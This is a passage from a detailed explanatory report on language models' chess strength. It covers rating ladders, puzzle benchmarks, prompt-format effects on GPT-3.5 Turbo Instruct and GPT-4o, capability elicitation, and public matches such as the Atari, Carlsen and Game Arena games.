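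A difference in token budget is harder to rule out. A million tokens is a very large allowance for one move. When Wen and colleagues tested the earlier OpenAI model GPT-5 on short tactical puzzles, it used 11,668 tokens per puzzle on average. At that rate, a million tokens would cover about 85 puzzles, and a 40-move game would take about 470,000. Sol may have used fewer tokens per move than that on the ladder, where a game at high effort cost at least $1.20, or about three cents a move. But there is little sign on the ladder that more reasoning would have helped. Sol gained about 280 points between low and medium effort but made no measurable gain beyond that, even though a game at extra high effort cost about 30 per cent more than one at high effort.

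A game also takes many turns, so performance can depend on how the harness handles what happens between them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a large effect of this kind for Sol. In one of the benchmark's puzzle games, no frontier model got past the first level in the official harness, but Sol finished all six levels once the harness kept its reasoning and condensed long conversations. This problem can't arise in a chess puzzle, which ends after one answer. As with Astra, the effect on Sol's ladder games is probably much smaller than on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

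Developers may also have trained their models more on puzzles than on whole games. A puzzle has one answer that a program can check, which suits current training methods, and anyone can make more puzzles with Epoch AI's published generator. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI did this, but the general risk led Epoch to build a second test in July 2026. *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) uses 100 positions, each with one best move, from a variant of another well-known game. Epoch keeps the game's identity, the prompt and the models' transcripts secret so that developers cannot prepare for the test. If a model did far better on the chess puzzles than on the secret ones, puzzle training could be the reason, but the model might also simply have read more about chess.

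### An average and a single error

A puzzle score is an average over separate questions, so a mistake on one puzzle lowers the score by one point in a hundred and doesn't affect the next puzzle. In a full game, one bad mistake can lose the game even if all the other moves were good.

If a player blunders on a share b of its moves, and each move carries the same independent risk, its chance of playing n moves without a blunder is

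(1 − b)^n

For b = 0.05 and n = 40, this is 0.95^40, or about 0.13, the same as for a model with a legal-move rate of 95 per cent.

| Moves that are blunders | Expected blunders in 40 moves | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 2% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 5% | 2 | 13% |
| 10% | 4 | 1.5% |

A player who blunders on 1 per cent of moves gets through a 40-move game without blundering about five times as often as a player who blunders on 5 per cent. On a test that marked each move separately, they would score 99 and 95, and most readers would call them about equal.

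A player can blunder and still win, because the opponent may miss the blunder or make one in turn. Results therefore depend on how the two players' error rates compare. The risk of blundering also varies from move to move.

A puzzle score also cannot replace the 0.95 in the formula, because most moves in a game are easier than these puzzles or allow more than one good answer. If Sol found an adequate move only 64 per cent of the time, its chance of surviving 40 moves would be less than one in fifty million, but it won 12 of its 23 games at high effort. If a game instead contains three positions as hard as a puzzle, a player who solves 64 per cent of them gets through all three about 26 per cent of the time.

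The same arithmetic applies to people, however. Player D, who solved 47 per cent of the puzzles, would survive the three hard positions only about 11 per cent of the time and should do worse than Sol. Luck may have affected D's score, because a result on 19 puzzles is compatible with a true rate from 27 to 68 per cent. D and Sol may also differ on the other 37 moves. An experienced player makes most of their mistakes in difficult positions and very rarely leaves a queen where a pawn can take it. If D blunders on 0.2 per cent of the easy moves and Sol on 5 per cent, D has about a 10 per cent chance of a clean game and Sol about 4 per cent, despite Sol's better puzzle score.

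Those rates are invented, but the explanation fits Sol's results better than averaging alone. It only works if a model can solve hard problems and still fail at easy ones, and a test that examines the parts of chess separately provides some evidence of this.

### Five kinds of chess question

*ChessQA*, by Wen and colleagues, has five categories of questions: Structural (the rules and the position of the pieces), Motifs (standard patterns), Short Tactics (puzzles), Position Judgment (the engine's evaluation) and Semantic (written comments). The researchers tested 15 models in October 2025, some with written reasoning and some without, and allowed the reasoning models up to 32,000 tokens per question.

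GPT-5 with reasoning came first with 79.3 per cent overall. It got 97 per cent on the Structural questions but only 40 per cent on Position Judgment, where random guessing among the five options would score 20 per cent. It also wrote more for Position Judgment than for tactics, nearly 15,000 tokens a question, so brevity does not explain the low score.

Short Tactics was the hardest category for the models as a group, with a mean of 17.4 per cent. GPT-5 must have scored at least 56 per cent on it, because otherwise even full marks on Motifs and Semantic would not have brought it to its overall score. Yet two months later no frontier model had reached 40 per cent on Epoch AI's puzzles. *ChessQA* takes its puzzles from the public Lichess collection and keeps only those with short solutions, whereas Epoch generates new positions and removes the easy captures. So even knowing that a model solves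 chess puzzles well is not enough to predict its score on a particular set.

GPT-5 has a rating of 1085 on the ladder at medium effort, the level used in *ChessQA*. The interval runs from 688 to 1482, entirely below the Lichess median. A model can thus answer nearly every question about the rules, solve most short tactics and still lose to ordinary players. GPT-5's weak judgement of positions could partly explain this, since a player that cannot tell a good position from a bad one has little to guide it when there is no tactic to find.

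Reasoning raised total scores by an average of 14.7 points across the models tested with and without it. GPT-5 rose from 44.0 to 79.3 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 from 41.7 to 51.8. GPT-5 still made elementary mistakes with reasoning switched on. Wen and colleagues found that in some of its wrong answers it put a knight on the wrong square or invented a piece. In others it misapplied the rules, said that a solvable question had no solution, or analysed a position correctly and then chose the wrong move.

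A model can score 97 per cent on the Structural questions and still make such mistakes during a game. If it made one on 3 per cent of its moves, it would have only about a 30 per cent chance of getting through 40 moves without such a mistake. The real rate in games could be higher or lower, because many Structural questions require more than playing does, such as listing every legal move.

Wen and colleagues then tested how much misreading the board lowers scores by adding a plain list of the pieces and their squares to each question. All the information in the list was already in the FEN code. Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall score rose from 24.1 to 31.0 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose from 14.5 to 23.5. For these two models, some of what looked like poor chess was a failure to work out where the pieces stood. Sol is much stronger than either and may gain less from such help.

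## GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct: an old model that outplayed its successors

For some OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024, the form of the prompt mattered far more than adding a list of pieces did in the test by Wen and colleagues. Changing it could make the difference between club-level play and games that ended in illegal moves. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct on 18 September 2023, and people found the same day that it played chess like a fairly strong amateur. GPT-4 played much worse, although it belonged to OpenAI's next generation and was far more capable at most other things.

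GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct is a completion model, which continues the text it is given. A chat model such as GPT-4 is given a conversation, with special markers separating the user's messages from its own, and writes the next message. Both predict text in the same way, but a chat model works within this conversation format and has had extra training for it.

### Continuing a game record

Grant Slatton had recently tried to make GPT-4 play by giving it detailed instructions, descriptions of the board and room to reason in writing. He hoped for a rating of about 1000, but GPT-4 lost badly to an engine that searched a single half-move ahead. A reader advised him to stay close to a pure list of moves. With the new model, Slatton (2023) used the opening of a grandmaster game in PGN, the standard file format for chess games. A shortened prompt of this kind looks like this:

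```
[White "Carlsen, Magnus"]
[Black "Nepomniachtchi, Ian"]
[Result "1-0"]
[WhiteElo "2885"]
[BlackElo "2812"]

1. e4 c5 2.
```

The record stops just before White's second move, so the most likely continuation is that move. A program reads the move from the model's output, adds it and the opponent's reply to the record, and sends the updated record back to the model. The model never writes out any reasoning.

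Played this way, the model beat level 4 of the Stockfish engine on Lichess, whose rating Slatton put at 1700, and lost respectably to level 5, which he put at 2000. It attempted no illegal moves. According to a post in the thread, after the model made a bad move, it could still predict the engine's punishing reply. It had some of the information it needed to avoid the mistake, but because it predicted one move at a time, it had no chance to use that information. The post suggests that a small amount of search could take such a model past 2000.

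Adam Karvonen, who later studied how a small chess model represents the board, automated the test. The results quoted in Slatton's thread cover 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4. The model made 8,000 moves, of which 99.7 per cent were legal, and the longest game lasted 147 moves. Karvonen, too, estimated its strength at about 1800. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who plays casually, found that the model could beat him, while GPT-4 couldn't finish a game against him without making a few illegal moves.

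### Acher's 878 games

In the largest early comparison, *Debunking the Chessboard*, Mathieu Acher set four OpenAI models against a random mover and against versions of Stockfish weakened to estimated ratings between 1300 and 2000. His $100 budget paid for 878 games. The completion models received a game record like the one above. An illegal move counted as a loss.

| Model | Type | Games against Stockfish | Lost by illegal move | Estimated Elo | Games against the random mover | Lost by illegal move |
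|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | completion | 439 | 70 (16%) | 1696 | 61 | 16 (26%) |
| GPT-4 | chat | 94 | 30 (32%) | 1305 | 85 | 26 (31%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | chat | 30 | 28 (93%) | none | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| text-davinci-003 | completion | 52 | 51 (98%) | none | 21 | 21 (100%) |

Of the Instruct model's 70 illegal moves against Stockfish, 53 were the result "1-0", meaning that White had won, or the start of it, rather than a move. The model was nearly always playing Black at the time. Acher checked 48 of these positions with Stockfish and found that White had a forced mate or a large advantage in 44, so the model was in effect resigning. The prompt may have encouraged this, because both headers that Acher prints already record a win for White.

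Another eleven failures were the start of a written comment or an incomplete pawn promotion, such as "gxh8=" without the name of the new piece. That leaves six impossible piece moves in 23,066, or about one in 3,800. Nearly all of GPT-4's illegal moves were of this serious kind, 29 in 4,527, or about one in 156. By this count, GPT-4 made impossible moves about 25 times as often, even though Acher's program completed promotions for GPT-4 but not for the Instruct model.

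Acher's final estimate of the Instruct model's rating is 1750, give or take 50. This is higher than the figure in the table because it uses only games played at temperature 0. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of the next fragment; at 0 the model always takes the most likely one. At 0.8 the model's estimated rating fell from 1742 to 1519, presumably because it sometimes picked a less likely and worse move.

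The names in the header did not matter. Acher tried an invented tournament with scrambled players' names and measured the model's Elo rating at 1752. But both invented players still had ratings above 2600, so the experiment did not test whether the model would play worse in a record of a game between beginners.

All sixteen of the Instruct model's failures against the random mover were incomplete promotions or stray comments. It won 44 of the other 45 games and drew one. Acher also began 73 games with ten random moves, and the model made an illegal move in only two of them, so it can't have kept its moves legal just by reciting familiar openings. GPT-4 scored 58.5 points in the 59 games it finished legally against the random mover, but its illegal moves brought its overall score down to 69 per cent.

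### Two ways of showing a game to a chat model

Acher concluded that chat training had made GPT worse at chess, and called his results the first solid evidence of such damage on a well-defined problem. But the two models he compared also differed in their training data, which OpenAI had not described, and in their prompts. Acher told GPT-4 to act as a grandmaster and then sent it each move as a separate message. In the example he prints, every message is labeled as the user's, including those with GPT-4's own moves.

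*Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, a later study written in a research training programme in the winter of 2023–24, suggests that this way of presenting a game was itself a handicap. The researchers picked random points in recorded games and asked the chat model GPT-3.5 Turbo for the next move. One version of the prompt gave the whole game so far in a single block of notation, and the other gave each move as a separate message. The model made more illegal moves when the moves were in separate messages, and its legal moves were also worse.

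Small changes in wording also had large effects. Across the prompts that reliably produced output in the form of a chess move, between about 5 per cent and just over 25 per cent of moves were illegal. Repeating the instruction at the end of the user's message changed the result a lot, while removing a request to play at 2000 level hardly mattered. The Instruct model, given a game record, made illegal moves only 0.1 per cent of the time as White and 0.25 per cent as Black.

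The researchers also had Stockfish measure how much each legal move worsened the position. With the best prompts, however, they could not confidently distinguish the chat model from the Instruct model on this measure. The comparison is somewhat biased in the chat model's favor, because difficult positions where it fails to find a legal move are left out of its average. Still, its moves were not clearly worse, as they should have been if it had lost its chess ability in chat training.

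### Dynomight's two posts

In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight published *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, which tested 13 models against Stockfish at its lowest setting. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that the models ranged from a small Llama, one of Meta's open models, to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, and that all got the same query. Every model played terribly except GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which was by then more than a year old.

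Dynomight proposed four possible causes. Large models might learn chess in their initial training and lose the ability when developers train them to follow instructions. OpenAI might have trained the Instruct model on more chess games. Some network designs might suit chess better than others, or training on other kinds of data might leave less of the network's capacity for chess.

The other models' failure was not enough to tell which of these explanations was right. Some were base models, which are trained only to predict text and are normally tested by giving them a text to complete. A reader quoted in *Rauno's Shortform* objected that Dynomight had given them instructions instead. The open base models may have failed because they knew little chess, or because the instructions did not bring out what they knew.

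Dynomight's second post, a week later, was mainly about changes to the prompt, though Dynomight also experimented a little with further training. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, summarises the result: GPT-4o, a chat model, came to play almost as well as the Instruct model. Two changes had the biggest effect:

- The prompt included three examples, each with a position from a game and a valid next move. Willison calls the gain from this change huge.
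- The prompt had GPT-4o write out the entire sequence of earlier moves before adding its own. Dynomight called this "regurgitation".

Willison describes the gains only in words, so they can't be converted into Elo points. Neither change could have taught GPT-4o much chess, because three sample moves are far too few to learn from and the repeated game contains only what was already in the prompt. GPT-4o must already have had most of the skill it showed.

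There are two plausible reasons why repeating the game helps. Willison suggests that it lets the model reconstruct the state of the board, since the network runs once for every fragment it writes and can process each move again. The other reason is that it turns the task back into completion. A chat model's move normally comes straight after the marker that opens its message, but once GPT-4o has written out forty moves, the next one follows the fortieth directly, as it would in a file of recorded games. Dynomight's result fits both explanations.

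The examples have to be good. In the fine-tuning study, adding three examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse. They showed only the format of an answer, with no game attached, and one of them, "aRxd3#", isn't valid chess notation because the rook's letter should come first.

### Training data, format or damage

OpenAI reported in its December 2023 paper on weak-to-strong generalisation, in a passage Willison quotes, that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, and only games whose players were rated 1800 or higher. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text. A network that predicts moves well tends to predict the kind of moves in its data, including the bad ones, so the filter removed much of the weak chess that GPT-4 would otherwise have learned to imitate.

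The passage concerns GPT-4, and OpenAI has not described the Instruct model's data. The Instruct model plays well enough that its data probably included a similar collection of games, and early estimates of its rating, about 1800, match the filter's threshold. That match may be a coincidence, because the estimates come from games against weakened engines and may not be on the same scale as the ratings of the players in the data.

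Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a stronger version of this explanation in *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026), his April appearance at Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026*. He attributed the large improvement in chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to "a huge amount of chess data" that someone at OpenAI had decided to add, and recalled that many people had taken the improvement for general progress. He prefaced the claim with "I think" and said he had seen it on the internet, so he was recalling public reports rather than inside knowledge. The weak-to-strong paper confirms that GPT-4 had chess data, but the quoted passage doesn't give the amount or establish that the data were new.

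Training data alone can't explain the ranking, because GPT-4 was trained on the games too and still played badly as a chat model. The completion format isn't enough either. Acher gave text-davinci-003, an older completion model, the same kind of game record, and it made an illegal move in 72 of 73 games, after twelve moves on average. Good play seems to have required both a network that had learned from many games and a prompt that looked like a game record.

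The case for lasting damage from chat training is weaker. Slatton favoured it at first, partly because Boris Power of OpenAI had put GPT-4 at about 1800, far above the public chat version. If Power's figure and the public model's results were both right, something between the two versions had hidden or destroyed the skill. But GPT-4o's recovery shows that in at least one chat model the skill was mostly hidden. The Instruct model also counts against this theory, since OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions without ruining its chess.

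In the fine-tuning study, researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further on good chess moves, using each of the prompt formats. The versions trained on whole game records ended up playing similarly, while those trained on separate messages stayed clearly worse. None made legal moves as consistently as the Instruct model. The researchers took this to mean that either the chat format or chat training does harm that fine-tuning fails to repair. Commenters replied that the fine-tuning may have been too short or too light, since OpenAI's service probably adjusts only a small set of added weights. Settling the matter would require testing the same network before and after chat training, with the same game record.

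### Three years later

In mid-November 2026, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct was still the highest-rated non-reasoning language model on the Lichess-anchored ladder:

| Model, without reasoning | Released | Rating | Legal-move rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 99.6% | 118 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 645 | 97.5% | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 303 | 95.0% | 202 |
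| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | 86.9% | 204 |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | −53 | 83.5% | 211 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | June 2023 | −250 | 75.6% | 259 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's rating has an interval of 1545 to 1741. By the Elo formula, it would score about 997 points in a thousand games against GPT-5.2 without reasoning. It is also rated higher than GPT-5.6 Sol at all four levels of effort, although their intervals overlap at every level except low. Its games cost less than four cents each, a small fraction of what Sol's cost. Google's and OpenAI's best reasoning models have overtaken it.

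The rating of 1643 is lower than the early reports suggest. Acher treated his 1750 as a FIDE rating, which would be about 1980 on Lichess by the ladder's conversion. The difference most likely comes from the estimated strength of weakened Stockfish, which Acher advised readers to treat with caution. The legal-move rates agree much more closely, at 99.6 or 99.7 per cent in Acher's, Karvonen's and the ladder's games.

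Only 83.5 per cent of GPT-4o's moves on the ladder were legal. Even with the ladder's one retry per move, it would forfeit about two-thirds of 40-move games if its errors were independent, however well it judged positions. The ladder tested the version of 20 November 2024, and Willison's post is dated the next day, so Dynomight must have used an earlier version. Unless the two versions differed greatly in chess, the prompt accounts for most of the gap between GPT-4o's score of −53 on the ladder and its play for Dynomight, which was almost as good as the Instruct model's.

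GPT-4 also played legal moves more often in Acher's games against Stockfish (99.3 per cent) than on the ladder (86.9 per cent). The opponents were different, and OpenAI may have changed the model between the two tests. But the prompts also differed. On the ladder, the model receives a FEN code, a drawn board and the game so far, and must reply with a move in UCI notation. Acher asked for the next move in standard notation, which is closer to the games in GPT-4's training data. A familiar format may help a model that learned chess from game records more than a fuller description of the position does.

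### Testing for an ability that a prompt can hide

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it has. A successful test proves that the model has the ability, at least in the conditions of the test, but a failed test could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the test didn't elicit it, and you can't tell which from the score alone. Anyone who had tested GPT-4o in November 2024 with a single ordinary chat prompt would have concluded that it could hardly play, but a week later Dynomight got it to play well.

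Even people looking for hidden chess ability underestimated it. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* responded to popular videos of ChatGPT making absurd illegal moves by arguing that it could play at a rating of about 1000 with the right prompt. Its author later added a note that this estimate was too low, because GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct played at 1800 to 2000. But GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct is a separate model, so the note doesn't establish that ChatGPT itself was that strong.

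*Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* found that the format of the prompt still affected a model's score after the model had been fine-tuned on the task. Testers commonly fine-tune a model first as a safeguard, expecting a little training to bring out whatever it can already do. In these experiments, though, a fine-tuned score did not show what the same model could do with a better format. The researchers were concerned with safety tests, such as the organisation METR's tests of whether a model can copy itself and adapt. Many people might try many prompts on a released model, and nobody knows in advance which format works best for an unfamiliar task.

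Commenters on the study accepted the results but thought its title claimed too much. The study covers one model and one game, and GPT-3.5 had probably seen an enormous number of games in one exact notation, which would make it unusually sensitive to any other notation. A task without such a standard format might show a much smaller effect.

Testers also have to decide how much help is fair. Acher could have raised the Instruct model's score by completing its promotions automatically or by asking again when it wrote "1-0". He did neither because he was unsure whether he would still be testing GPT or a corrected version of it. Completing "gxh8=" with a queen makes a small chess decision for the model. Dynomight's request to repeat the game leaves every chess decision to the model, so any strength that appears afterward must be its own.

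## Public matches: the Atari program, Magnus Carlsen and the Game Arena tournament

The best-known chess defeats of language models are single public matches, in which nobody checked whether another prompt would have led to better play. In June 2025 ChatGPT lost to a chess program written for a 1970s games console, and in July it lost to Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player. Many people took the console's win as proof that language models cannot reason. A tournament that Google organised that August provides much better evidence, because it had fixed rules and was followed by thousands of further games.

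### ChatGPT against Video Chess

Robert Caruso, an engineer at the software company Citrix, described the console match on LinkedIn. He had been discussing the history of computer chess with ChatGPT. According to PC Gamer's *ChatGPT got 'absolutely wrecked' at chess by the 48-year-old Atari VCS*, ChatGPT then offered to play Video Chess to see how quickly it could win. Atari released Video Chess in 1979 for its 2600 console. The program takes up four kilobytes and, by Caruso's account, looks one or two moves ahead. Stilwell (2025), in *An Atari 2600 console ‘absolutely wrecked’ an AI model*, adds that it has no stored opening moves, moves its king around aimlessly and sometimes gives up pieces for nothing. Caruso ran it in an emulator at the beginner level.

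ChatGPT was running GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, so the match provides no evidence about reasoning models. OpenAI had released the reasoning model o3 two months earlier, although Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT 'got absolutely wrecked' by Atari 2600 in beginner's chess match* (2025) calls GPT-4o the company's newest model.

Caruso gave GPT-4o a starting layout to help it identify the pieces, and it first played from the Atari's graphics. It confused rooks with bishops, missed pawn forks and kept losing track of the position. When it replied that the icons were too abstract, he switched to standard notation, but its play did not improve. Time Extension (2025) quotes him as saying he had to stop "awful moves" and correct the model's picture of the board several times a turn. GPT-4o conceded after 90 minutes.

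Published accounts differ on how many games were played. Time Extension describes a single match, Tom's Hardware mentions "initial losses", and Laptop Mag's *ChatGPT may be the smartest software ever* says the Atari won repeatedly. GPT-4o kept asking to start over, so Caruso may have restarted an unfinished game several times. Futurism points out that there is no video, so nobody outside the match can confirm the number.

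Caruso blamed the model's inability to track the position from one turn to the next. The Decoder's *ChatGPT lost badly to Atari's 1979 Video Chess engine* also attributes the loss to poor memory rather than a lack of knowledge. Caruso's observations mostly fit this explanation. When GPT-4o had the position right, he found some of its advice "genuinely impressive". But he also saw it try to move captured pieces on turns when its view of the board was otherwise accurate.

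The Lichess-anchored ladder also suggests that memory was not the whole problem, because GPT-4o received the current position at every turn there and was still rated below the random mover. Caruso next matched the Atari against Microsoft's Copilot, which asked for and received a screenshot after every Atari move. PC Gamer reports that Copilot had already lost two pawns by the seventh turn. GPT-4o played well for Dynomight, so a better prompt might have helped more than a better view of the board.

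In *An Atari game from 1979 “wrecked” ChatGPT in chess*, Hong collects replies from engineers at IBM. One of them, Chris Hay, argues that chess is a search problem, whereas a language model only predicts the next piece of text, so nobody should expect it to play well. This argument is overstated, because GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct played at club level only by predicting the next piece of text. Hay also bets that ChatGPT could probably win if it were allowed to write code and keep notes on the game, which is more plausible.

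Video Chess is a weak opponent, but a program that looks even one move ahead will usually take a piece left undefended. The match is decent evidence that GPT-4o, in a long ordinary chat, made mistakes basic enough for such a program to exploit. It isn't enough to estimate a rating or an error rate. Caruso's help also makes the result hard to interpret, though GPT-4o would presumably have lost faster without it.

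### Carlsen's game

On 10 July 2025 Carlsen posted screenshots of a game he had played against ChatGPT while travelling. ChessTV's *Magnus Carlsen vs ChatGPT* identifies the model as GPT-4o, and *Magnus Carlsen, world's number one chess player, defeats ChatGPT in chess match* (Ngo, 2025) gives the length as 53 moves. Carlsen captured all of ChatGPT's pawns without losing a piece.

Carlsen seems to have been playing to meet this private challenge rather than to checkmate as quickly as possible. ChatGPT's closing message listed both facts and told him that he had fulfilled his "win condition". Firstpost's *Magnus Carlsen forces ChatGPT to resign in chess game* (2025) quotes ChatGPT as writing "As agreed, I resign".

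We can learn almost nothing about ChatGPT's strength from its loss to Carlsen. His FIDE rating is 2840, and by the Elo formula even a good club player rated 1800 would score about one point in 400 games against him. His comments are more useful. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Loses in a Game of Chess Against Magnus Carlsen* quotes him telling ChatGPT that it had "played really well in the opening" but had failed to follow it up. ChatGPT estimated his strength at 1800 to 2000, which is far too low, though he didn't need to play better than that to win a single game against a weak opponent.

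### Eight models in a knockout

On 5 August 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions, launched Game Arena with a three-day chess exhibition. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025) lists the eight entrants: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Claude 4 Opus from Anthropic, Grok 4 from Elon Musk's xAI, DeepSeek R1, and Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The organisers seeded them from preliminary games. Each match lasted up to four games, and the loser was eliminated.

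The models received text only and had no tools. After an illegal move, a model had three retries and lost the game if they all failed. The Lichess-anchored ladder allows only one retry. If 5 per cent of a model's attempts were illegal and its errors were independent, it would lose this way on about six moves in a million.

Kimi K2 nevertheless forfeited all four of its games against o3, none of which lasted more than eight moves. Even a model whose attempts were illegal half the time would have less than a 3 per cent chance of forfeiting all four games that early if its errors were independent. Kimi K2 must have failed nearly every time once it reached a difficult position, or repeated the same misunderstanding on each retry. In *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*, Pinhata (2025) reports that Kimi K2's comments in some games put the pieces on the right squares but got their moves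 wrong, while in another game it misplaced the pieces. It played well while it followed known openings.

The other three quarter-finals also ended 4–0. At most half of the sixteen games finished in checkmate; illegal moves decided the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude 4 Opus and at one point had two queens and an advantage worth 32 pawns, but it still left pieces undefended before delivering checkmate.

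Grok 4 looked the strongest on the first day. Pinhata wrote that language models commonly struggle to see the whole board, understand how the pieces interact, and make legal moves, and that Grok 4 had so far shown none of these weaknesses. Two days later, Grok 4 lost the final to o3 by 4–0. The BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* reports that Grok 4 lost its queen repeatedly. Musk had already called its earlier success a "side effect" and said that xAI had "spent almost no effort on chess". If so, Grok 4's chess ability came from its general training, but only xAI could confirm that.

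The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura said during the final that Grok had made many mistakes and that OpenAI's model had not. But o3, OpenAI's model, also blundered in one of the games, which Luke McShane printed in his *Spectator* column *LLM chess* (2025). The two models played ten sensible moves of the Sicilian Defence, a heavily analysed opening. Then o3 advanced a pawn that had been shielding its queen from a bishop. Grok 4 attacked the queen, and o3 defended it instead of moving it, so it lost the queen for a bishop. Four moves later Grok 4 took a pawn with its own queen, on a square where o3's knight could attack the queen and king together. Grok 4 lost its queen too, and eventually the game. McShane called the play "woeful", but also a huge step forward from a couple of years earlier, recalling the elementary blunders and illegal moves that ChatGPT had made soon after its release.

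### The table behind the knockout

The final ended 4–0, but the worse player could still have won it, because four wins in four games are compatible with a true winning rate as low as 40 per cent. The organisers had also selected the exhibition's games from a larger set.

Kaggle based its ranking on an all-play-all competition, in which every model plays every other. Google had promised more than a hundred games per pair, but when the first table came out, Kaggle gave the figure as "40+", according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025). The table put o3 at an estimated human rating of 1686 and Grok 4 at 1395.

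In this case the table is consistent with the knockout result. A gap of 291 points gives o3 an expected score of 0.84 per game, and if there were no draws it would win about half of all four-game matches 4–0. The absolute ratings are less certain. Particle.news' *OpenAI’s o3 Sweeps Grok 4 to Win Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition*, an automated news summary, reports that Carlsen put o3 near 1200 and Grok 4 near 800. Those estimates would keep the order but lower both ratings by several hundred points.

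*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, September 2026) describes the method in full and gives results for eleven models available in February 2026. Each pair played 40 games, 20 with each colour, so each model played 400. At every turn the model received the position as a FEN code, a list of all the moves played so far, and instructions to reason step by step and play its strongest move. It got no list of legal moves and no explanation of what was wrong after an illegal move. The designers included both the FEN code and the move list because some early models struggled with FEN codes but handled move lists well.

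The same eleven models, except Claude Haiku 4.5, also played poker. The last column gives their winnings per hundred hands, measured in big blinds, the larger of the two compulsory bets that open each hand:

| Model | Chess rating | 95% interval | Poker winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | 1217–1428 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | 1205–1405 | +5.5 |
| o3 | 1009 | 928–1107 | +29.7 |
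| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 849–1018 | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 701–868 | +27.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | 556–725 | −19.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | 425–603 | −94.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 163–323 | +17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 124–277 | +12.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | 50–211 | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | fixed | −10.1 |

The chess scale sets the weakest model at zero, so o3 did not get worse when its rating fell from 1686 to 1009. It led Grok 4 by 236 points, close to its 291-point lead the previous August. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 eight months after o3, but it played no better in these games.

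Every model ran at its provider's default settings, which may have affected the rankings considerably. On the Lichess-anchored ladder, Gemini 3 Pro Preview is rated 1963 at high reasoning effort and 623 at medium. If some providers' defaults allow much less reasoning than others', the Game Arena rankings partly reflect differences in default settings.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also used Stockfish to estimate each side's chance of winning throughout each game. The models were roughly level in the opening, and gaps between them appeared in the middle of the game. Illegal moves also tended to come later. In games with many retries, only about 10 to 20 per cent of the retries came in the first half. The two Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 retries a game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 regularly needed more than five and often more than ten. A frequent error was leaving the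 king in check.

All this matches what Carlsen noticed in his own game, probably because the models had memorised openings. They almost always chose the Sicilian Defence. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues illustrate their prompt with a game that begins with the same nine moves by each side as the game from the 2025 final. To test whether this habit had affected the ranking, they ran a second competition in which each game started from one of 20 popular pairs of first moves. The order hardly changed, apart from the two Gemini models swapping places within the margin of error. But popular first moves still lead to well-known positions, so this is only a mild test of how the models cope without memorised openings.

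### What the organisers think games measure

Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* argues against relying on fixed sets of questions. A model may have seen the answers in training, and the best models eventually score too close to the maximum for the test to tell them apart. Having people judge the answers avoids both problems, but the results then depend partly on the judges' personal preferences. A game has an objective result, and it gets harder as the opponents improve. Google calls the outcome of models' games "a robust signal of their general problem-solving intelligence".

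The argument about saturation is sound, because two models can always play each other, however good both become. The argument about memorisation is only partly right, since the models had plainly memorised openings. It is stronger later in the game, when most positions are new and most of the differences between the models appeared.

In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026), a product manager at Google DeepMind, also claims that language models play by pattern recognition and "intuition", much as humans do. Kelly cites the Gemini models' written reasoning, which mentions pawn structure and king safety. But such phrases are common in chess books, and a model could write them without basing its move on them. To show that these ideas guide the moves, researchers would need to change the written reasoning and see whether the moves change too.

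A more basic objection is that models ranked only against each other may all be weak. Their ratings show only relative strength, so the table would look the same whether its leader were a master or a beginner. When Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, announced the launch, he said that models were doing "not very well atm", and Google conceded that specialised engines would beat all of them.

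Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues partly answer the objection by playing the models against Stockfish at several strengths and converting the results to a scale of engine ratings. They warn that the conversion is less reliable outside the range of those opponents. The Lichess-anchored ladder is a separate check. If Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rating of 1963 on the ladder corresponds to its 1325 in Game Arena, the last-placed Game Arena model would be at about 640 on the ladder, not far above the random mover's 400. This is a rough estimate because the harnesses and settings differ, but it suggests that the February field ranged from little better than random to club level.

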